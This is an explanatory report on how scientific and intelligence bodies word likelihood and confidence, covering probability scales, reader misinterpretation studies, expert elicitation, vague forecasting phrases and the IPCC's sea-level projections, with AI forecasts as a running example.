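American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015. They use seven bands for the likelihood of an event. They judge their confidence separately, from the basis for the assessment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and their own understanding of the subject. They may report both, but must not put them in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

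The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, published its probability scale in 2018. Its experts combine all the uncertainties they have identified into a probability, or range of probabilities, that the answer to a well-defined question is correct. Weak evidence widens the range, so they don't need a separate confidence level. If they cannot give any probability, they report that the assessment is inconclusive.

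| Term | US intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | not used | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| Roughly even chance (EFSA: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | not used | 1–5% |
| Almost no chance (EFSA: almost impossible) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

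The same word can stand for different probabilities in American intelligence reports, EFSA opinions and IPCC reports. An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while an EFSA expert would call it "about as likely as not". If the chance were 85%, the analyst would call the event "very likely", but EFSA and the IPCC would call it only "likely". A government office that receives all three kinds of report should translate the words into percentages before comparing the reports.

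Doctors and medical researchers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) to judge evidence about treatments. They rate their certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems, which the IPCC briefing lists as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from the ones in question. Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when an observed effect is very large. GRADE has no scale for the probability of a future event. A review may report that a drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range of 5 to 35, and rate its certainty in that estimate separately.

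Only the intelligence directive bans combining likelihood with confidence, and only within a single sentence. The IPCC allows the combination but expects most findings to be stated with one or the other. EFSA's experts express both as one probability.

Each system would lead to a different statement about the AI claim. An intelligence analyst in Team A's position could write that AI systems will probably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2030, then state in the next sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate. A food safety panel that had to answer the question might give a probability range of 40% to 90%. A GRADE reviewer would lower the rating for indirectness, because the tests measured shorter and tidier tasks than month-long projects. The intelligence format is the most useful of these for a minister deciding whether to prepare, because it gives both a probability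 and a separate measure of how well founded that probability is.

The US National Academies prescribe no common scale for their consensus reports, so committees choose their own words. In 2017 a committee on the health effects of cannabis sorted its evidence into five classes, from "conclusive" down to "no or insufficient". In 2019 a committee on quantum computing wrote that it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a machine within ten years that could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, but gave no percentage. A reader of both reports cannot tell whether "highly unexpected" is a stronger or weaker judgement than "limited evidence", one of the cannabis committee's classes.

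### Expert elicitation

When test results and models cannot supply a probability, advisers can get one from specialists through expert elicitation, a structured method designed to reduce the known faults of committee discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. The InterAcademy Council had recommended formal elicitation for key results where practical, and under the 2010 guidance, IPCC authors should consider it.

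The organisers first define the event so that everyone answers the same question. The version of the AI claim given above, with its date, number of hours and pass mark, is specific enough. The organisers also choose specialists with different backgrounds, since nine people from similar AI companies may all overlook the same things.

The organisers may then ask calibration questions, whose answers they know but the experts do not. For AI, they might ask what score the best system achieved on an obscure test in a particular month. Each expert gives a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain the true answer about nine times. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would score that low only about once in 7,000 attempts. A score of seven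 is harder to interpret, since a well-calibrated expert will score seven or lower about 7% of the time. Ten questions can therefore reveal severe overconfidence but can't reliably rank good experts.

Next, each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it before any discussion. During the discussion, someone who expects rapid progress might learn that a widely used test contains flawed tasks, and a sceptic might hear about a result that a company has not yet published. A facilitator keeps the most senior person from dominating. The experts then revise their estimates, again in private. In a variant called the Delphi method, the experts never meet but exchange anonymous answers and comments over several rounds.

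Finally, the organisers combine the estimates, and their choice of method can change the likelihood term they publish. Suppose three experts put the AI claim at 40%, 70% and 90%. The average is 67% and the median is 70%, both "likely" on the IPCC's scale. If the organisers weight the experts by their calibration scores, and the expert who said 40% scored best, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is then 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 54%, which is "about as likely as not".

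Supporters of weighting argue that people who know the limits of their knowledge deserve more influence. Critics reply that a few calibration questions measure skill imprecisely, and that recalling recent AI test scores is a different skill from predicting what AI will do in 2030. Equal weights are easier to defend when the calibration questions are few or unlike the forecast. With either method, the organisers should publish the separate estimates, because a minister given only the average of 67% would not know that the experts' estimates were 40%, 70% and 90%.

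An advisory committee without the time or money for a full elicitation can still have each member write down an assessment before the group discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest for authors. This takes a few minutes and records how far apart the members were at the start.

### How consistently authors apply the scales

*Uncertainty* cites two counts of calibrated language in IPCC reports. Mach and colleagues (2017) found more of it in the fifth assessment than in the fourth. Janzwood (2020) extended the count to three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. He also interviewed 14 people, including chapter authors and IPCC officials.

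The summaries for policymakers in the fourth assessment averaged 4.3 calibrated terms per page. The summaries of the 2019 land and ocean reports had about 11. Confidence levels made up 79% of these terms in the summary on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on the oceans. Ratings of evidence and agreement, from which authors derive the confidence levels, were common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Someone who reads only a summary therefore learns how confident the authors are but not whether the doubt comes from limited evidence or from disagreement.

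The summaries also left out nearly all of the chapters' low-certainty findings. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments might ask why they should read about weak findings. Leaving these findings out suits a reader who wants to know what scientists have established, but it is riskier with a new technology, because a government may most need to prepare for the possibilities with the weakest evidence.

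Authors' backgrounds seem to affect which scale they choose. In the report on 1.5°C, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms and had 42% of the report's authors with experience in the physical science working group. But that chapter may also have had the most numerical evidence, and counting words cannot separate the two explanations.

The interviews showed that authors understood the scales differently. Most treated the grid as a formula for turning evidence and agreement into confidence. Two thought that stating a confidence level adds something, because authors then take personal responsibility for the judgement. One regarded "very likely" and "very confident" as practically the same. Most of the others saw a likelihood term as the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, which authors still had to judge for themselves. A team projecting glacier loss reported medium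 confidence because its models were fairly simple, and was unsure whether the guidance required this. Some authors added the terms only after writing the text, and many blamed a lack of time.

These findings show that authors use the scales in different ways, but not how often two teams would rate the same finding differently, because each chapter covered its own evidence. Measuring that would require separate groups to rate identical claims, as in the experiment with Teams A and B. Also, only two interviewees had worked on a physical science report, the kind of report that uses likelihood terms most.

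Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines about how they interpret confidence and likelihood terms (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). Physical scientists were more familiar with the IPCC's guidance on the terms than other experts. An AI panel of computer scientists, economists and lawyers should expect a similar gap, and its members would benefit from rating the same few claims for practice before they start writing.

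The newest proposal is *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, the lead author of the IPCC's 2010 note. They write that the guidance is hard to apply and often leads to confidence statements that rest on expert judgement rather than on a process others could repeat. They recommend basing confidence on systematic reviews where these exist, and offer interim steps where they do not. Their framework covers studies that measure what a climate policy achieved, so it would be better suited to judging whether an AI safety law has reduced accidents than to making a forecast for 2030.

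Janzwood's main recommendation would also work for forecasts. Each chapter team would decide at the start how to turn ratings of evidence and agreement into confidence levels, apply that rule throughout and publish it. Teams A and B might still disagree about AI in 2030, but a minister could read their rules to find out why.

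## Wording a probability so that readers take it as meant

Authors can follow every rule for choosing a likelihood term and still mislead readers, who bring their own meanings to words such as "likely". Psychologists have measured how far those meanings differ from the official ones and have tested several ways to bring the two closer.

### How readers take the IPCC's words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values they thought it could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of probability terms at any time.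 Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one.

Volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the term 53% of the time when the sentence gave no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. The table alone helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers' ranges that lay wholly inside the official one from about 6% to 14%.

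Most of the errors were towards 50%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, and it was still 17% when a range below 10% was printed beside the words. The test sentences may explain part of this, because the researchers had rewritten some as double negatives to balance the terms. One called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

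A much larger study followed in 2014, which Budescu (2016) summarised for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries, answering in 17 languages, read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the table of terms, and the other saw the range printed next to each term. In every country, readers took the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range roughly doubled the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning for the two extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Across all the terms, the share rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, so most estimates still fell outside the intended range.

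The printed ranges also made readers' interpretations more alike across languages, which matters to any body that advises many governments. Without numbers, the differences can be large. *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers strayed much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more among themselves. Later research found that printed ranges also help readers interpret the scale that American intelligence analysts use.

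The IPCC did not adopt the change. Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) asked some IPCC authors about the study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC would do well to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms as intended. Budescu and his co-authors describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone reads a word as they do, and people under that illusion would see no reason to object.

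Another remedy is to change the official ranges to match what readers already take the words to mean. Budescu and other researchers based such ranges on the everyday meanings American participants gave the words, then checked them against British and Australian participants' answers. About 40% of estimates matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

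Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead readers to think about different things. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read either that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups put the probability at around 20%. When asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the area would not flood, such as its distance from the river, compared with 20% of the "small possibility" group.

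Readers also took "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagreed. In another experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about 3°C of warming and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree | Readers who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| Small probability of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
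| 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The researchers suggest that people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure, so the word hints at disagreement. They recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for outcomes that have scientific support. The effect was weaker when the projected change was larger than readers expected. The participants were members of the British public, and the researchers note that nobody has yet tested whether scientists and policymakers react the same way.

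The choice of phrase can also affect what people do. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) found that players of a computer game were less likely to leave an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". A bare number drew attention to the event about as strongly as "a small probability" did, so none of the three is neutral. "A small probability" or a number is better for an unlikely outcome that a government ought to prepare for, while "unlikely" suits a claim that readers can safely set aside.

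### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In the first, participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, either alone, with a minimum and maximum, or with a sentence saying that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the numerical range and 3.5 with the sentence.

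Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, but the sentence lowered it by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website saw different versions of an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the reported rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain but did not measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

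These figures described the present, while advisers on new technology mostly write about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, tested both. They showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a statement about what share of older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10% to 34% around the central figure of 17% slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A vague sentence about uncertainty slightly reduced trust in both. In a second study, ranges had a similarly small effect on trust whether the figures described current COVID-19 deaths or forecast future ones.

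Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Kreps and Kriner, who found in 2020 that people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a wide range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. An adviser who gives a wide range for a frightening outcome may therefore lose some trust. But the evidence as a whole suggests that the loss is usually small, and that saying "there is uncertainty about this" reduces trust more than giving a range does.

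### The British probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts have their own scale, the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0%, up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
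| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, for example between 20% and 25% and between 75% and 80%. The UK government says the gaps are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. Few analysts could defend a distinction between 19% and 21%, and if the ranges touched, that distinction would sometimes decide which word they used. In the American scale in *ICD 203*, "likely" ends at 80%, where "very likely" begins, so a tiny change in an estimate can change the term. On the British scale, the term changes only when the estimate shifts by about five points or more.

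The gaps between the terms' ranges mean that an analyst whose best estimate is 22% has to round it to fit a term. No term covers an exactly even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%.

The government says it chose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, as Budescu recommended to the IPCC. "Highly likely" therefore begins at 80%, whereas the IPCC's "very likely" begins at 90%. Readers may still misunderstand some of the terms. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski used an online quiz to gather more than 150,000 judgements of such phrases, including "realistic possibility", and found that people can interpret the same words very differently.

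British assessments normally use words such as "likely" in the text and print the yardstick of percentage ranges separately, because the government thinks a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This is similar to the arrangement that helped readers least in the 2009 experiment, in which they could look up the IPCC's table. Writing "likely (55–75%)" would still show that the estimate is imprecise, and readers wouldn't have to look up the range.

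### Vague formulas in technology assessments

Many technology assessments use no scale for stating probability. They rely on stock phrases that fit almost any probability, so readers decide for themselves which one is meant.

"Could" and "may" can mean any probability above zero. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One minister can take that as a 1% chance and another as 40%, and neither has misread it. Such words can also make an unimpressive chance sound attractive. Juanchich (2024) reports that 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30-35% chance". A minister might likewise fund a technology that "could" cut emissions but reject it if told it had a 30% chance of doing so.

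"Plausible" usually means only that a story is coherent, so it can describe an outcome with a probability of 2% or of 70%. An official who regularly reads British intelligence reports may equate it with "realistic possibility" and assume nearly even odds. Another may take it as a polite word for "imaginable".

"Cannot be ruled out" excludes only a probability of zero. Writers tend to use it for remote dangers, but it is equally true of an event with a 30% chance. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives an example from a report by the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences. The report states that major abrupt changes in the climate system "cannot be ruled out" as warming increases, and also that they are "considered unlikely in this century". A politician can quote only the first statement to make the danger sound pressing, or only the second to dismiss it.

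"No evidence that" describes the state of research and implies no particular probability. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an AI system can do something dangerous, and they have a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability nine times in ten and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If it would detect the ability only one time in five and finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 44%. If nobody has run a test, it stays at 50%. An adviser could write "there is no evidence that the system can do this" in all three cases, and a busy reader would probably be reassured each time. The adviser should say who looked, how they looked, and how likely they were to find the ability if it existed.

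"In the foreseeable future" doesn't specify a period, and the example of human-level AI showed how much a probability can depend on the period it covers. People can't see as far ahead when a technology is changing quickly, so the phrase offers the least reassurance about the technologies that worry people most. A specialist who follows AI closely may mean two years, while an energy minister deciding on a power station may read it as twenty.

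"Decades away" appears more definite, but the writer may mean the earliest possible date or the date by which the chance reaches 50%. If a specialist means a 50% chance within thirty years and thinks the chance is the same every year, the event has a 21% chance of happening within ten years. If the chance reaches 50% at twenty years instead, the ten-year figure is 29%. A policymaker who hears "decades away" and makes no plans for the next ten years is ignoring that risk.

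The UN panel writes that, if the current rate of improvement continues, AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take human programmers days or weeks. Its figures would have supported a date range instead of "soon". On the same projection, agents would complete tasks of one or two working weeks between about September 2026 and September 2027, and month-long tasks between spring 2027 and spring 2028, both with a success rate of about half. A legislator who read "soon" as "within five years" would have far less time than expected.

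### Rewriting one of the UN panel's forecasts

The UN panel's undated list includes "integrated AI and robotics" in its medium-term group. A reader could take this to mean something that has already happened, since AI helps steer cars and warehouse machines, or could picture a household robot that does whatever its owner asks.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), the rules for British intelligence assessment, offer a template. They require a judgement that evidence could in principle prove wrong, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Here is one possible version of the item, in which the forecast, the figures and the description of the evidence are all invented:

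> There is a small probability (20–30%) that, by 31 December 2031, a robot on general sale will complete at least eight of ten listed household chores without human help in homes it has never entered. The panel has low confidence in this estimate because manufacturers have shown demonstrations but no independent group has tested a robot in unfamiliar homes.

Most of the first sentence defines the event. Budescu, Broomell and Por advise authors to define events as precisely as possible. They point out that readers of an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation may disagree over "large" and "abrupt" as well as over the probability. For the robot, the list of chores, the pass mark and the unfamiliar homes define the event, and they also rule out a rehearsed demonstration.

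The date makes "medium-term" specific. "Small probability" and the range appear together, in line with the experiments on printed ranges, and the phrase is positive because a ministry that funds care for older people might want to prepare even at 25%. The range is narrower than the IPCC scale's 0–33%. The 2009 experiment also supports the narrower range, since volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

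The confidence level has its own sentence so that readers don't attach it to the wrong claim. Future Earth criticises an IPCC paragraph that describes both the temperature at which tipping points occur and the rising risk of crossing them, then ends in "medium confidence", because readers cannot tell which claim the label covers. Under the IPCC's stricter rule, authors could not publish a probability with low confidence. British analysts can, because they rate their confidence as high, moderate or low separately from the probability.

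The rewritten sentence covers much less than the original. A panel would need separate sentences for factories, hospitals and farms, and its members might take hours to agree on the list of chores. They might also discover that they had different machines in mind when they agreed on "integrated AI and robotics".

### Objections to numbers

The British government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure would look too precise. This is a good argument against writing "27%" but a weaker one against "20–30%", because readers notice the width of a range. Words are also imprecise, and an author cannot control how readers interpret them. Budescu and his co-authors suspect that readers often disagree more about the meaning of an IPCC term than the scientists disagreed about the probability.

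Words have one advantage for report writers, who can all sign a sentence containing "likely" even if they would choose different numbers. They can also all sign a range wide enough to include their estimates, and readers can see how wide it is.

Poor numeracy is a more serious difficulty. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, cite research showing that people with weak number skills often misinterpret probabilities, and that even doctors struggle with risk estimates. Participants in the COVID-19 study by Kerr and colleagues found the version with a numerical range the hardest of the three to understand. Printing the word and the range together helps readers with both weak and strong number skills. It improved understanding in the 2014 study, though much misunderstanding remained.

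Officials might also ask an AI model to turn the numbers into plain words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine language models simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same term for the same prediction, but they did not reliably choose stronger terms for higher probabilities, even when the researchers gave them the exact figure. Seven of the nine were small models, and newer ones may do better. For now, anyone who uses a model to summarise an assessment should keep the original figures beside the model's wording.

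People can also misuse a published probability for political ends. An opponent of regulation can quote "only 20%", and a supporter can quote the top of the range. If the event happens, a newspaper may report the experts' one-in-five estimate as a blunder. Vague wording offers little protection from these risks. Critics of the IPCC have used its uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether, and "could" and "cannot be ruled out" are just as easy to quote selectively. A published range at least lets readers see when somebody has quoted only one end of it.

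## Reporting disagreement and outcomes that cannot be ruled out

A range printed beside a likelihood term shows how unsure a group of advisers is, but the group must first agree on the range. One member may think its upper end is far too low, while another thinks the danger is hardly worth mentioning. The group's rules for agreeing on its text largely determine how much of this disagreement reaches a minister.

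### Rules for agreeing a text

Suppose 39 of 40 experts on a panel put the chance of a disaster at about 2%, and the fortieth, who has studied it most closely, puts it at 30%.

IPCC authors try to settle disagreements by argument, a process Bommasani describes as reasoned agreement rather than voting. Authors who still disagree can set out the rival interpretation in their chapter, and a report can include dissenting comments. If one expert in forty disagreed, that view would probably get a paragraph in the chapter. Getting it into the Summary for Policymakers would be harder, because the summary is short, any government can object to any line, and a finding that only one author believes is easy to object to.

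Committees of the US National Academies also aim for consensus, but a member who can't accept the result may write a dissent, which the Academies publish with the report. In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, the majority concluded that the shift to smaller, lighter vehicles had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, disagreed and gave their reasons in an appendix. Dissenting means publicly disagreeing with colleagues, so a member with milder doubts may settle for softer wording in the main text.

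The *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on its content. He could include an unusual view, such as the 30% estimate, even if most of the writers thought it wrong, or he could leave it out. Bengio has often warned in public about catastrophic risks from AI, so readers may wonder whether he considers unusually relaxed views as fairly as unusually worried ones.

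The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" among its members, where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous". Members don't have to endorse every point, so any of the forty experts could sign the report as written while rejecting parts of it, and readers would not learn which parts. The panel is supposed to document disagreement under its mandate, so it could be more specific in later reports.

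### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

Experts who project sea-level rise have faced an outcome they thought possible but couldn't calculate, which is that ice sheets might flow into the sea faster. Warming raises the sea because water expands as it heats up and because ice on land melts, but ice sheets also lose ice by flowing into the sea. Early in 2002, a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf in Antarctica, broke up within five weeks. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce either event. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m, according to an article by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues that Grist excerpted at length.

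The authors of the IPCC's 2007 report therefore knew that their models were unreliable on a process that might matter a great deal. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, describe four options that these authors had:

- They could use the models anyway and explain their faults.
- They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish all of them.
- They could present their figures as a probable lower bound.
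- They could add up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well, assume that ice flow would stay much as it was, and describe in words what was missing.

They chose the last option and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 m by the end of the century. They also wrote that they understood the missing effects too poorly to give "a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise" (quoted in Lowe and Gregory, *A sea of uncertainty*, 2010). The top of the range was a third lower than in the 2001 report, although scientists had since watched parts of West Antarctica change much faster than the models predicted.

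*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compiles the IPCC's figures up to 2013 and those of 74 studies. The table adds the IPCC's 2021 range.

| IPCC report | Rise by the end of the century | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
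| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | 5% to 95% range, across scenarios |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | "Likely" range (at least 66%), across scenarios |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | "Likely" range (at least 66%), across scenarios |

The ranges look more alike than they are, because the same beliefs produce a narrower 66% range than 90% range. For the highest emissions, the 2007 report gave a 90% range of 0.26 to 0.59 m of sea-level rise. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the 66% range would be about 0.33 to 0.52 m. The 2013 report's likely (66%) range for high emissions was 0.52 to 0.98 m in 2100. The dates and emissions scenarios differ slightly, but nearly the whole range moved up in six years, mainly because the 2013 report included faster changes in the ice sheets.

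The 2013 range still left out one possible source of sea level rise. Where ice rests on bedrock that lies below sea level and slopes down inland, a retreat that has begun may continue on its own. According to the 2013 report, this instability could add up to several tenths of a metre, but its likelihood couldn't be estimated well enough to include it in the range. A likely range also gives planners no information about the highest 17% of outcomes, as Garner and colleagues point out.

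In 2021 the IPCC's summary put the likely rise in global sea level by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 m under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". The IPCC gave this statement low confidence and drew the possibility as a dashed line on the same graph as the main projections. "Cannot be ruled out" is vague on its own, but the IPCC also gave a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a reason, though no probability for planners to use.

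### What coastal planners did

Some governments did not rely on the 2007 range. The Dutch Delta Commission concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100, as did several other assessments that RealClimate (2010) lists. Britain's official 2009 climate projections included a separate extreme range of 0.93 to 1.9 m for planners to test their defences against.

Both countries had scientists who could work out what the IPCC had omitted. A coastal authority without such help had to rely mainly on the published range. Oppenheimer told IEEE Spectrum that his impression was that officials and reporters took the range as the full story. He cited the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who was using it to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal.

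How much the omission mattered also depended on what people were building. Garner and colleagues compared the probability distributions in studies published since 2013. The studies' estimates of the 95th percentile, a level with a 5% chance of being exceeded, ran from 0.21 to 0.48 m for 2050 and from 0.53 to 2.43 m for 2100. The designers of a coastal nuclear power station had to consider the argument over ice sheets, most of which a town repairing a promenade for the next 25 years could ignore.

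### Whether consensus makes advisers too cautious

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to expected outcomes, that policymakers then become anchored to the published numbers, and that more extreme possibilities get overlooked. The IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution to sea level rise after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet. Oppenheimer and colleagues saw a parallel in assessments of the ozone layer, which had played down doubts about whether the models included all the relevant chemistry. After scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, reactions missing from the models turned out to explain it.

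Agreement can lower the upper limit that scientists publish. Suppose five scientists think the sea could rise this century by at most 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m, respectively. If they publish only the rise that all five accept as possible, their upper limit is 0.6 m. If they publish a range wide enough to include every opinion, it is 2.0 m. All five can sign either version, so agreement lowers the limit only when they seek the first kind.

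Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report on physical science, and other IPCC authors called several of the article's statements misleading in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed out that the summary did describe the missing ice. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that the summary put the numbers in a prominent table and the caveats in the text, and that people often quoted the 59 cm without any caveat. Both sides described the summary accurately, but the reply is more convincing about how people used it. Garner and colleagues also found that caveats tend to disappear from headline numbers.

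Brysse and colleagues argued more broadly that scientists "err on the side of least drama". They said that scientists ask for stronger evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one because their profession values restraint, and that critics who accuse scientists of alarmism make them more cautious still. To support this, they compared past projections with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report implied a sea-level rise of under 2 mm a year, but satellites and tide gauges showed 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. In interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses had often been more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports. Hansen (2007) had already written that scientists seemed to gain authority by disputing a 1978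 warning about West Antarctica.

Some scientific projections have also been too high. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. A 1986 projection put sea level rise by 2100 at 3.1 m, and some extreme models put it at 4 to 9 m. In 2008 Tad Pfeffer and colleagues calculated how glaciers would have to behave to produce such a rise and found anything much above 2 m "physically untenable", as Mongabay reported in *Sea level rise likely limited to 2-6 feet by 2100* (2008).

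In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would put out no more such press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues use this episode to explain why scientists became cautious. A hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open in the Arctic in 2011.

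The sea-level figures also cannot yet prove the 2007 authors wrong. At a steady 3.3 mm a year, the sea would rise 0.33 m in a century, well inside their range, and it would pass 0.59 m only if the rise kept speeding up. Brysse and colleagues accept that it is too early to know. Several of the 2007 authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had, and the papers that offered other methods came out too late to use. Those methods also had weaknesses. Semi-empirical models, some of which put the rise at about 2 m, extend the past relationship between temperature and sea level into the future, and Rahmstorf (2010), who helped develop them, conceded that nothing guarantees the relationship will hold. Part of the gap between the IPCC and individual studies comes from the percentiles they chose to report.

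The sea-level case shows that a summary can lead readers to underestimate how severe a danger could be, even when every sentence in it is defensible. It is weaker evidence of a general bias in science. Brysse and colleagues looked at a few climate measurements, and on hurricanes they found the IPCC slightly more forceful than a later group of ten experts. Oppenheimer also co-wrote both that paper and O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), *The rapid disintegration of projections*, which attributes the missing West Antarctic figures partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how they worked together. The three papers are therefore not independent. Garner and colleagues, a different group, found that most upper estimates of sea-level rise under high emissions exceeded the IPCC's.

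### The 2024 interim report on AI

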